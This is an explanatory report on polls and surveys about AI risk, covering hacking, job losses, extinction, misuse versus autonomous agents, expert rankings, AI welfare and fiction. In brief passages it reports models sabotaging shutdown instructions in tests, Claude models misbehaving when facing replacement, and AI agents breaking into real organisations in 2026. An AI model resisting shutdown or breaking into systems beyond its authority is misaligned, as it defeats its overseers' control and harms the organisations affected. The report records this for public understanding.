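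"AI hacking" could mean an agent breaking into a computer without being told to, or a criminal using a model to break into one. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, which separated the two kinds of attacker, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12% gave no opinion.

Respondents had to choose the greater of two concerns, so the 33% leaves out people who feared autonomous agents but feared the other threat more. The result is therefore compatible with the CBS News poll from the same month, in which most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

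The share of Americans who both see a high risk of hacking (73%) and worry more about agents than about people (33%) could be anywhere from 6% to 33%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Multiplying the two percentages gives about a quarter, but that assumes the two opinions are unrelated. Even an exact figure would not measure fear of infrastructure sabotage, because neither question mentioned power, water, hospitals or banks, and hacking can also affect computers that hold only minor data, such as a shop's mailing list.

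A better poll would name the service, the attacker and the period. For example, half the sample could say how likely a foreign government is to use AI to cut off power to a large American city within five years. The other half would answer the same question about an AI system acting without human instruction. The difference between the two results would show how much people's answers depend on the attacker.

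Which protections would work also depends on who the attacker is. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question did not specify how the switch would work, but AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports the survey, lists several possibilities, including withdrawing access to a model and cutting off a data centre's power or network connection. Either could stop an agent running on its developer's computers, but would do little against the attacker the Gallup survey asked about, a foreign government, if it ran its own model in its own data centre.

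### Data centres and ordinary power cuts

When people say that AI threatens the power grid, they often mean its demand for electricity rather than an attack. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. If demand grows faster than supply, bills may rise, and in a severe shortage grid operators may have to cut off some areas to keep the whole network from failing.

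*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, apparently describing the same poll, gives the reasons as electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%). These are ordinary complaints about large industrial sites. In the October ABC poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their community, including 78% in rural areas and 69% in cities.

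Some of the opposition to data centres seems to be about AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with guardrails such as safety requirements, security standards and help for displaced workers. None of the listed guardrails would lower electricity bills or save water. Either many opponents had wider objections to AI or they preferred any option that sounded responsible, and the answers don't measure fear of sabotage in either case.

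People also distrust the grid for reasons unrelated to AI. Power 107's *More than a third of American voters don’t trust U.S. power grid* (2026) describes a March survey of 2,659 registered voters in which 55% completely or somewhat trusted the grid and 37% did not. A voter who lost heating for three days after an ice storm, for example, would have good reason to answer "distrust".

### From a computer break-in to a power cut

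People disrupted essential services long before language models could have helped them, so the expectation that foreign governments will attack infrastructure has some historical basis. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry spread between computers without anyone directing each step and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

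A break-in does not always cause physical disruption. An intruder in a utility's office network may be able to read email but have no way to reach the equipment that opens circuit breakers or valves. Staff can sometimes work around the damage. The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours by sending engineers to operate the equipment by hand. An attack can also cause disruption without reaching the equipment. In 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol.

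AI could make the first stage, the break-in, faster and cheaper. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to a vetted group of defensive partners. Hospitals, banks and utilities use much of the same software as everyone else, so they are exposed to the same flaws, and they may be slow to fix them. A waterworks cannot stop pumping to install an update, and a hospital scanner may depend on software that its manufacturer no longer maintains. Early access gives defenders a head start, but each machine stays vulnerable until its flaws are fixed.

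Testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measure these abilities by having models attack simulated computer networks. These simulations can show whether a model can carry out a long series of steps without human help, but if the network has no live defenders, they cannot show whether security staff would notice the intruder and lock it out. Software also cannot fully reproduce a pumping station, with its decades-old controllers, mechanical safety valves and operators who can switch to manual control. A model's success in a simulation may therefore overstate the danger to a large, well-defended bank. It is a better guide to the danger to a small town's waterworks where nobody monitors the network at night.

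Such tests also provide little evidence about whether an AI system would attack on its own, because the testers tell the model to attack. The AI Policy Institute cites controlled tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down. These are more relevant to revolt, but sabotaging a shutdown instruction is very different from shutting down a power station. The break-ins by agents that developers disclosed in 2026 are closer to the feared attacks because they affected real organisations, but the developers described intrusions into computer systems and reported no loss of power or water. For now, the case for fearing that an agent will black out a city on its own requires inferring physical damage from computer break-ins, whereas human attackers have already caused disruptions.

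## How these fears rank against jobs, misuse and other worries

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites research in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The research came from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The two findings are compatible because most people can share a worry and still rank it last. Other polls show much the same order, except that people rank keeping AI under human control about as high as protecting jobs.

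### Rating and ranking

Polls can ask people to rate each worry separately, or to rank the worries by putting them in order or picking the biggest. Suppose 100 people rate three worries from 0 to 10, and all give jobs 9, relationships 8 and extinction 7. If the pollster counts any score above 5 as concern, all 100 are concerned about extinction, but if the pollster asks for their biggest worry, all 100 name jobs. Newspapers could accurately report either that everyone is worried about extinction or that it is the lowest concern of the three.

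A ranking doesn't measure how strong the worries are. Another 100 people who score jobs 3, relationships 2 and extinction 1 would produce the same order without being worried about anything. In a third group, 30 people might score extinction 9, higher than anything else, while the other 70 score it 1. More people in this group than in the first would name extinction as their top worry (30% compared with none), but fewer would be concerned about it (30% compared with 100%).

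Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said his main concern about AI was job loss, including his own. He also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people, and said people relate to it. A poll that asked only for his biggest worry would record his concern about jobs but not his comment about the film.

A third method is to ask people what worries them without showing them a list. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which surveyed about 1,500 adults online, notes that the choice between this method and ratings depends on the research question. Unprompted answers show what people are already thinking about, while ratings show how they respond once someone has mentioned a danger.

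Questions that ask for a "top three" have a similar limit. A critic in the discussion of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that people who list AI among the three most likely causes of extinction may disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause it. One person may expect extinction within decades, while another considers every cause on the list far-fetched.

### What Seismic asked

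Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, published in July 2025, describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* lists the European countries as Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents said how they expected AI to affect a range of issues over the next five years. A Swedish follow-up by the think tank Futurion (2026) used the same approach, asking whether AI would make each issue better or worse in five years.

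The Inquirer's reporters didn't name the study behind Seismic's ranking. If it was this survey, "lowest" would mean that people were less inclined to expect AI to make existential risk worse, not that they ranked it last among their own fears. The five-year limit would also push extinction down the list. Someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity in 2050 could still expect little change by 2030, while someone who expects AI to take office jobs probably expects it to start soon.

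In the Swedish results, the top worries depend on whether issues are ranked by importance or by AI's expected effect on them. Swedes considered war and terrorism, and crime and violence, the country's biggest problems, and they expected AI to make both worse. But they were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment.

Seismic has a stake in how these fears rank. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Seismic or for campaign and policy organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Evidence that people care more about work and relationships supports that argument. But pollsters who don't campaign on the issue have also found that extinction ranks last.

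### Extinction and loss of control

The safest comparisons come from a single survey, in which the same people answer questions about several dangers at about the same time. The table shows two Ipsos polls that used probability samples. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes the first, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, and Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* covers it item by item. The Pulse of NH reported the second, the ABC poll of October 2026.

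| Danger | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025: concerned, or agreed | ABC, October 2026: "high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Political chaos caused by US rivals | 77% | – |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | – | 73% |
| Permanent or widespread job losses | 71% | 65% |
| Consequences people cannot control | 67% | – |
| AI replacing human relationships | 66% | – |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | – | 62% |
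| Electricity use | 61% | – |
| Economic inequality | – | 54% |
| Danger to humanity's future, or extinction | 58% | 33% |

Extinction or a danger to humanity's future ranks last in both columns, even though a majority in the first column's poll agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk. At least 29% of adults in that poll must have both agreed with this and worried about permanent job losses.

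The 58% in the first poll agreed only that AI "could" risk the future of humankind, while the 33% in the second called the risk high, so the drop does not mean that fear declined. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

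The difference in wording also changes how far extinction trails job losses. The gap was 13 points in the August 2025 poll and 32 points in the ABC poll. Many people apparently think that extinction is possible but not very likely, and that widespread job losses are likely.

Fears of less drastic losses of control rank much higher. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67% expected consequences that people could not control, within four points of the share worried about jobs. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people becoming unable to decide things without AI, within three points of the jobs figure. In AP-NORC's October poll, roughly eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. If both shares were exactly 80%, at least 60% of adults would have given both answers.

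AP-NORC asked about priorities rather than expectations, and the other two questions cover more than revolt. For example, a person who cannot find the way home without a phone has lost some ability to decide things alone, but not because of a revolt. Even so, Seismic's last-place ranking for existential risk does not show that the public cares little about control. An AI system could escape correction and do great damage without killing everyone, and far more people seem to take that kind of danger seriously than expect extinction.

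### Jobs and the trouble with comparing polls

Recent polls support very different figures for fear about jobs:

- 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers (Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026).
- 71% of adults were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025).
- 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities (Quinnipiac, March 2026).
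- 65% of adults saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (ABC, October 2026).
- 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete (Quinnipiac, March 2026).

These polls can't reliably show whether Americans fear extinction more than unemployment, because the questions covered different people at different times. Some were about what respondents feared, others about what they expected or what they thought would happen to other people. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% for human survival with the last figure would suggest that Americans fear extinction more than twice as much as unemployment, while comparing it with the first would suggest that jobs worry them more.

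The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, while 30% of workers worried about their own jobs, up from 21%. Most workers expect AI to damage the labour market without expecting to lose their own jobs to it. Some will be plumbers or nurses who feel secure, and others are perhaps too optimistic. Among the youngest adults, born between 1997 and 2008, 81% expected fewer opportunities.

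Personal risk therefore can't fully explain why jobs rank above extinction. People may worry about their children's prospects or what mass unemployment would do to their town. Job loss is also easier to picture than extinction, because nearly everyone knows someone who has been made redundant.

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. AI ranked first only because the question was about work. When *The Argument* asked voters about political issues in general, few named AI among their top two.

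Rankings also obscure how often people hold several of these worries at once. In its September 2026 poll, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. A general distrust of AI may explain both, or worry about jobs may make people more willing to believe other warnings. Someone who ranks jobs first may still think AI might turn on people.

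### Children, relationships and privacy

Worries about children appear most clearly in questions about schooling. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in education, compared with 55% for their daily lives and 45% for health care. The education figure had risen ten points in a year. The question covers adult students as well as children, but Quinnipiac also said in an April 2025 release that Americans broadly shared a concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation.

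In the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, concern about relationships was eight points higher than concern about humanity's future. Reuters' story, carried by the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, describes the worry as people giving up relationships with others for AI companions. Such companions are already on sale, so this change needs no technical breakthrough.

Privacy is harder to rank. Government surveillance was one of the six dangers in Morning Consult's February 2026 poll, but the results were so close that sampling error could easily change their order.

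Environmental worries rank in the lower half of the August 2025 list, with 61% concerned about AI's electricity use. In AP-NORC's poll, most adults considered it highly important to limit environmental harm, but more said the same about human control and about jobs. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

### People using AI and AI acting alone

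More Americans fear what people will do with AI than what AI will do on its own. When respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 were asked to choose between the two, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Among those who chose one or the other, the split was about 61% to 39%.

CBS News and YouGov found the same order when they asked about the two dangers separately. Most adults worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried about people using models to harm others.

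The most common worry in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll was also about misuse, with 77% worried that America's rivals could use AI to cause political chaos. Reuters linked that worry to realistic fake videos, which were already common. People may find misuse more believable than revolt because it only requires someone with a familiar motive to use a new tool. To fear revolt, they also have to believe that an AI system could pursue a harmful goal nobody gave it.

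People emphasize error and misuse more in their own explanations than in their answers to closed questions. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. The third reason could refer to operators losing control of AI systems or to weak legal limits on companies. Civiqs collected these answers before developers disclosed their agents' break-ins in 2026, so people might mention autonomous harm more often today.

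### The public and the experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts on 24 risks in late 2025. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

Each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each of the 24 risks. They chose weapons and cyberattacks a little over twice that often, but nearly three-quarters of them left it out of their top three.

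The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided up the list. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts, are closely related and might have ranked first as a single item. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both.

The experts, like the public, ranked misuse high. Saeri and colleagues define "weapons and cyberattacks" as people using AI as a tool, for example to write malware or design a biological weapon. The "dangerous capabilities" category covers abilities, such as deception and cyber-offence, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own misdirected goals. Neither category matches Quinnipiac's "autonomous AI agents".

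Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend, is a closer match. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17% if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. They put the chance for weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 28%. Misuse had a narrower lead in the experts' estimates than in Americans' answers to Quinnipiac's forced-choice question.

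The experts and the public differ most clearly on jobs. Inequality and unemployment was not among the experts' five most common choices, but in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, only political chaos worried more adults than job losses did. The experts still saw an 11% chance of inequality and unemployment reaching catastrophic levels by 2030, even if organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce AI's dangers.

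The two groups may also disagree about biology. Respondents to Seismic's survey expected AI to help most with biosecurity and pandemic prevention, whereas the experts' most common concern includes AI-assisted biological weapons. But the word "prevention" may have made respondents think of vaccines, and AI could both improve vaccines and help someone make a dangerous virus.

Even among the experts, the ranking depended on the question. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among their top concerns but twentieth by severity. Experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but they rated severity only for risks they knew well. The five highest severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their exact order means very little.

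None of the experts' figures measures fear of extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe hurricane can cost that much. They cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that existential threat was not their main worry.

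## Concern for the welfare of AI systems beside fear of them

Some Americans fear AI and also worry about how people may treat it. AI welfare means the interests AI systems may have, such as not suffering. In American surveys, both fear of AI and concern for its welfare rose after ChatGPT appeared. Most people agreed that an AI able to feel would deserve respect. Far fewer would give it legal rights, and respondents were much keener to protect animals.

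### The AIMS survey

The main source is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Sentience is the capacity for feelings such as pleasure or pain. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, designed the survey partly to compare concern for AI with concern for animals and the environment. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, which covered 1,232 Americans in late 2021. Two more waves followed in 2023.

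*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) measures threat with three statements: that AI may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. In 2021, between 51% and 69% of respondents agreed with each, and agreement had risen by 2023. None of the statements mentions revolt, so someone who expects to lose a job to AI could agree with all three.

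In 2023, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, a more extreme statement that comes closer to a fear of revolt. That year 71% also agreed that sentient AI deserved respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for it, and most people did not back stronger steps such as joining demonstrations on its behalf. Legal rights could restrict people more than respect does, for example by stopping a company from deleting a model or a user from switching one off.

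The next wave, in November and December 2024, is the latest with published results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, questioned 1,099 adults through several commercial panels. On average, respondents were slightly fearful of AI and close to neutral about its welfare. On seven-point scales with a midpoint of 4, they averaged 4.72 for perceived threat, 3.98 for agreement that people should treat sentient AI well, and 3.81 for support for activism on its behalf.

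These questions were about sentient AI, which only 17% of respondents thought already existed, while 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure. Someone can agree that a sentient AI would deserve respect without feeling anything for ChatGPT. The 17% may also be too high, because careless clicking inflates rare answers in opt-in panels like these.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. These percentages exclude people who had no opinion. If a fifth of the 2024 sample had no opinion, 66% of the rest would be 53% of the whole sample.

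The Sentience Institute ran another survey wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it. The published figures therefore predate the warnings and break-ins of 2026, which could have raised fear, reduced sympathy or done neither.

### Whether fear and concern go together

*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the first three waves, reports that expected harm, moral concern for AI and the tendency to see AI as having a mind all increased between 2021 and 2023. That doesn't show that the same people changed in all three ways. If ten people in a hundred became afraid of AI and a different ten became sympathetic to it, both averages would rise without anyone changing in both ways.

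If the same people answered both questions in 2023, at least 19% must have agreed both that AI was likely to cause extinction and that sentient AI deserved respect. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 34% would have held both.

A comparison between two samples in 2024 also suggests that fear of AI and concern for it go together. The researchers surveyed a second sample of 1,510 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These participants felt less threatened by AI than the main sample did and showed less moral concern for it. They were also more liberal and less religious, and far more of them had talked to an AI (64%, compared with 29%), but differences like these did not reliably explain the gap.

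The Prolific participants also saw less of a mind in AI, which may be part of the reason. Someone who sees a mind in a chatbot may both fear its plans and worry about its suffering, but there is little reason to do either if it seems to be just elaborate autocomplete. In Pauketat and Ladak's *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, the tendency to see minds in AI was related to every forecast people made about sentient AI. Two samples are too few to establish this explanation, but it fits the survey results better than the idea that fear drives out sympathy.

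Support for a ban on sentient AI can't show whether concern for AI systems is stronger than fear of them, because either could lead someone to support the ban. One person may want it because creating something that can suffer would be cruel, another because a machine with feelings might resent its owners.

### Researchers and the public

Public concern about AI welfare might rest on a misunderstanding of the technology, so specialists' views are a useful comparison. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Both groups answered the same questions about "subjective experience", meaning the ability to perceive and feel from one's own point of view.

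Both groups thought it unlikely that AI already had such experience, with a median estimate of 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large probabilities. The public's median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, while the researchers' rose to 25% and 70%. The median chance that AI would never have such experience was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers.

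Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, while most researchers did not consider it necessary for any task on the list. Members of the public may therefore be more likely than researchers to take a convincing AI therapist's skill as a sign of feeling.

Respondents wanted to be roughly two-thirds confident that an AI had experiences before giving it some moral consideration (a median of 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers). Yet both groups put the chance that people could tell whether an AI had experiences at only 60%.

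Both groups agreed more than they disagreed that, if people were confident an AI could feel, it should be respected, protected by law and cared for like a pet. They gave the least support to autonomy, to civil and political rights such as voting, and to "computing rights" such as access to energy. They agreed much more strongly that the AI should have duties, including being honest and being held accountable for its actions. Many people would apparently accept such an AI into society as a subordinate, provided it behaved well.

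| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public agreeing | Researchers agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should start on safeguards now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without experience | 59% | 46% |
| It should have computing rights | 49% | 35% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |

The public was both more fearful of AI with experience and more willing to grant it computing rights. As in AIMS, the more worried group was at least as generous toward AI. The safeguards item in the first row did not specify who needed protecting, so that answer could reflect fear for people, concern for AI or both. Each respondent saw only half of the statements on danger and regulation, so about 410 members of the public responded to each one, giving a margin of error of about five points.

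In this survey, 31% of the public supported a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% opposed one. In the AIMS survey later that year, 66% supported banning sentient AI. Part of the gap may come from how the surveys treated people with no opinion. "Sentient" may also sound more alarming than "subjective experience" because it is the word science fiction uses.

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting AI with subjective experience than for protecting animals or the environment. Support was closer to that for protecting businesses. Respondents were divided over whether to protect an AI's welfare for the AI's own sake. Martínez and Winter (2021) found a similar order in an older survey of 1,061 American adults, reported in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about legal personhood and the standing to bring a lawsuit for nine groups,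 including corporations, unions, animals and people in the far future. Sentient AI came last, with about a third in favour in at least some cases.

### Anthropic and Suleyman on AI that may seem conscious

AI developers disagree publicly about whether to raise the subject of AI welfare. Dreksler and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which has begun to assess the possible welfare of its models, with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous".

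In April 2025, Anthropic said it should study when a model's welfare might matter, look for signs of preference or distress, and consider precautions that are easy to take. Its models can converse, plan and pursue goals, and scientists don't agree on whether such systems are or could be conscious. Some specialists think they could be soon. That August, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, while stating that it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status. If Claude feels nothing, users lose little, because they can open a new conversation.

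In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the models it retires from public use instead of deleting them, citing both the models' possible welfare and safety. The safety concern was that Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. On this reasoning, a model that expects to be preserved may resist shutdown less, whether or not it feels anything.

Also in August 2025, Suleyman warned about what he calls seemingly conscious AI, a system that would show the outward signs of consciousness, including a memory, a personality, apparent goals and claims about its own experience, without being conscious. He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, but thought developers could build a convincing imitation within a few years. He argued that some users would then lose touch with reality, and others would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, to the detriment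 of people, animals and the environment. He wanted developers to avoid encouraging the belief that AI is conscious and to build assistants that present themselves only as AI.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes four possible futures, depending on whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. Its worst case is that society wrongly believes AI is not conscious, because people could then inflict suffering on an enormous scale. The second worst is that society wrongly believes AI is conscious. Anthropic's precautions mainly guard against the first mistake, and Suleyman's design rules against the second. The ranking is a qualitative judgement and depends heavily on how likely machine consciousness is, which nobody knows.

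Suleyman's remedy has a drawback if he is wrong, because training a model never to mention feelings makes its statements useless as evidence of whether it has any. Training a model to talk about its feelings has the same drawback, since it would do so whether or not it had any.

Neither case depends on AI revolt, and people who campaign against AI catastrophe have usually given AI welfare little attention. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks did not mention AI suffering, and that the campaign group Pause AI put it last on its list. They name both human disempowerment and AI suffering as major risks, and recommend that nobody deliberately build conscious AI. Someone could support that recommendation out of either concern.

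### Feelings, goals and choice of words

When a company or a newspaper writes that a model "wants" something or is "distressed", readers may come to see the model as a being with a mind. If so, language meant to encourage concern for AI could also make revolt seem more plausible. Psychologists distinguish agency, which includes the capacity for planning and self-control, from experience, which includes the capacity for pain and pleasure (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). Writers can attribute agency to a chatbot by saying it is plotting its escape, or experience by saying it is lonely.

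The most direct evidence comes from four experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. The descriptions varied in whether Corion could turn itself on when it liked and choose its own goals, and in whether it had moods and felt pleasure in a cool breeze or felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and afterward they answered questions about AI in general.

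| Experiment | Participants | Self-directed Corion: perceived harm from AI | Feeling Corion: perceived harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Rose | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Rose |
| 3 | 741 | Rose | No clear change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Rose | No clear change |

Self-direction raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, and it also raised moral consideration for AI, so a single description can increase both fear and concern. Feelings also raised moral consideration, but they raised perceived harm only in the second experiment. That experiment did not specify whether Corion was self-directed, and participants who read about its feelings also judged it much more autonomous. They may have feared the independence they imagined rather than the feelings. In the two larger experiments, which specified both qualities, feelings made no clear difference to perceived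 harm.

The effects on fear were small. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen reader of the self-directed version would feel more threatened than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. In the largest experiment, self-direction accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. Self-direction did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments. All participants came from Prolific, whose users were less worried about AI than the main AIMS sample, so the effects might be larger or smaller among the wider public. The questions were about harm in general rather than revolt.

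These participants, however, read new facts about an AI rather than the same facts in more human-like words. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the wording itself in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans one of two versions of articles about language models or recommendation systems (programs that suggest what to buy or watch). Participants read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, they answered questions, including whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

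Hou and colleagues compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect)

A factor of 3 means the data are three times as probable if wording makes no difference as if it does. Someone who began with even odds would then consider "no effect" 75% likely. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control. For language models alone, the result on losing control was inconclusive.

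Another 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe. After one reading session, they saw AI's effect on society as more negative and were less confident in safety tests, but their answers about losing control did not clearly change. The questions about losing control may not be sensitive enough to detect a shift in so small a group, which weakens the evidence that wording has no effect on this fear.

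The articles also mostly attributed thought and action to AI, not feelings or wishes. Neither set of experiments tested what happens when a company describes a real model as distressed or reports that it does not want to be replaced. The Corion results suggest that readers would find the second description more threatening, because it implies a goal that could conflict with people's. Hou and colleagues also found some sign of influence in the other direction. After reading the catastrophe articles, people used more human-like language to describe a chatbot conversation. That change had no comparison group, so part of it may have come from doing the writing task a second time.

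## How fiction, news and social media spread the fear

*R.U.R.* (1920), the play by Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", combines fear of artificial beings with concern for their welfare. In it, a factory makes artificial people to do humanity's work. Helena, who belongs to a league that wants better treatment for the robots, persuades a factory scientist to make them more like humans. Some of them come to resent their masters and lead a revolt that kills every human except one builder. People have lost control well before the revolt, because they have handed over nearly all work to the robots and stopped having children.

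### The robot revolt plot

The American writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that a created being will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. He was tired of the plot, and in 1942 he gave his fictional robots three laws, the first of which forbade harming a human being. The robots still caused trouble, usually because the laws conflicted or someone worded an order loosely. In the story "Runaround", a man casually tells a robot to fetch a chemical that two men need to survive. The chemical is in a dangerous place, and the robot circles it for hours, caught between obeying and protecting itself. The robot endangers the men because its goal is badly specified, without any hostility towards them.

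*The Terminator* (1984) returned to the older plot, with a military computer network that controls weapons, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the Associated Press poll story that Fortune carried in October 2026, Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up the film, also said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. But the future he described in detail was one of self-driving trucks running day and night on his local highway. He seems to have used the film to describe feeling helpless, and it may not have caused that feeling.

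### Whether stories cause the fear

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly from the English-speaking West. In a 2019 article, they grouped the works by four hopes, each with a matching fear. They paired the hope of a longer life with the fear of losing one's humanity, ease with becoming obsolete, gratification with alienation from other people, and power over enemies with an uprising. On this account, the fear of revolt comes with the wish for a powerful weapon, because a machine strong enough to defeat an enemy could also defeat its owner.

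They and Kate Coughlan then surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about the eight stories. Only two, in which AI makes life easier or longer, made more people excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought "AI" meant robots.

Neither study can show that fiction causes fear. Researchers would need to compare people who grew up with robot stories to otherwise similar people who didn't, but almost all Americans and Britons have heard of *The Terminator*. Fear could also shape fiction, because studios choose subjects that already trouble their audiences. The film was about as familiar in 2021 as in 2026, but concern about AI in Pew's polls rose sharply in between. Familiarity with the film therefore can't explain the rise by itself, although it may affect how people interpret new events.

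Some writers argue that people learn the fear from their culture's stories. They contrast Frankenstein's monster, which Western children inherit, with Astro Boy, a robot hero who first appeared in the early 1950s and whom Japanese children grew up with. In Ipsos figures published in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their news media, governments and recent economic growth, which could also help explain the gap. And when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in seven countries in the 2000s, the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype of a robot-loving country suggests.

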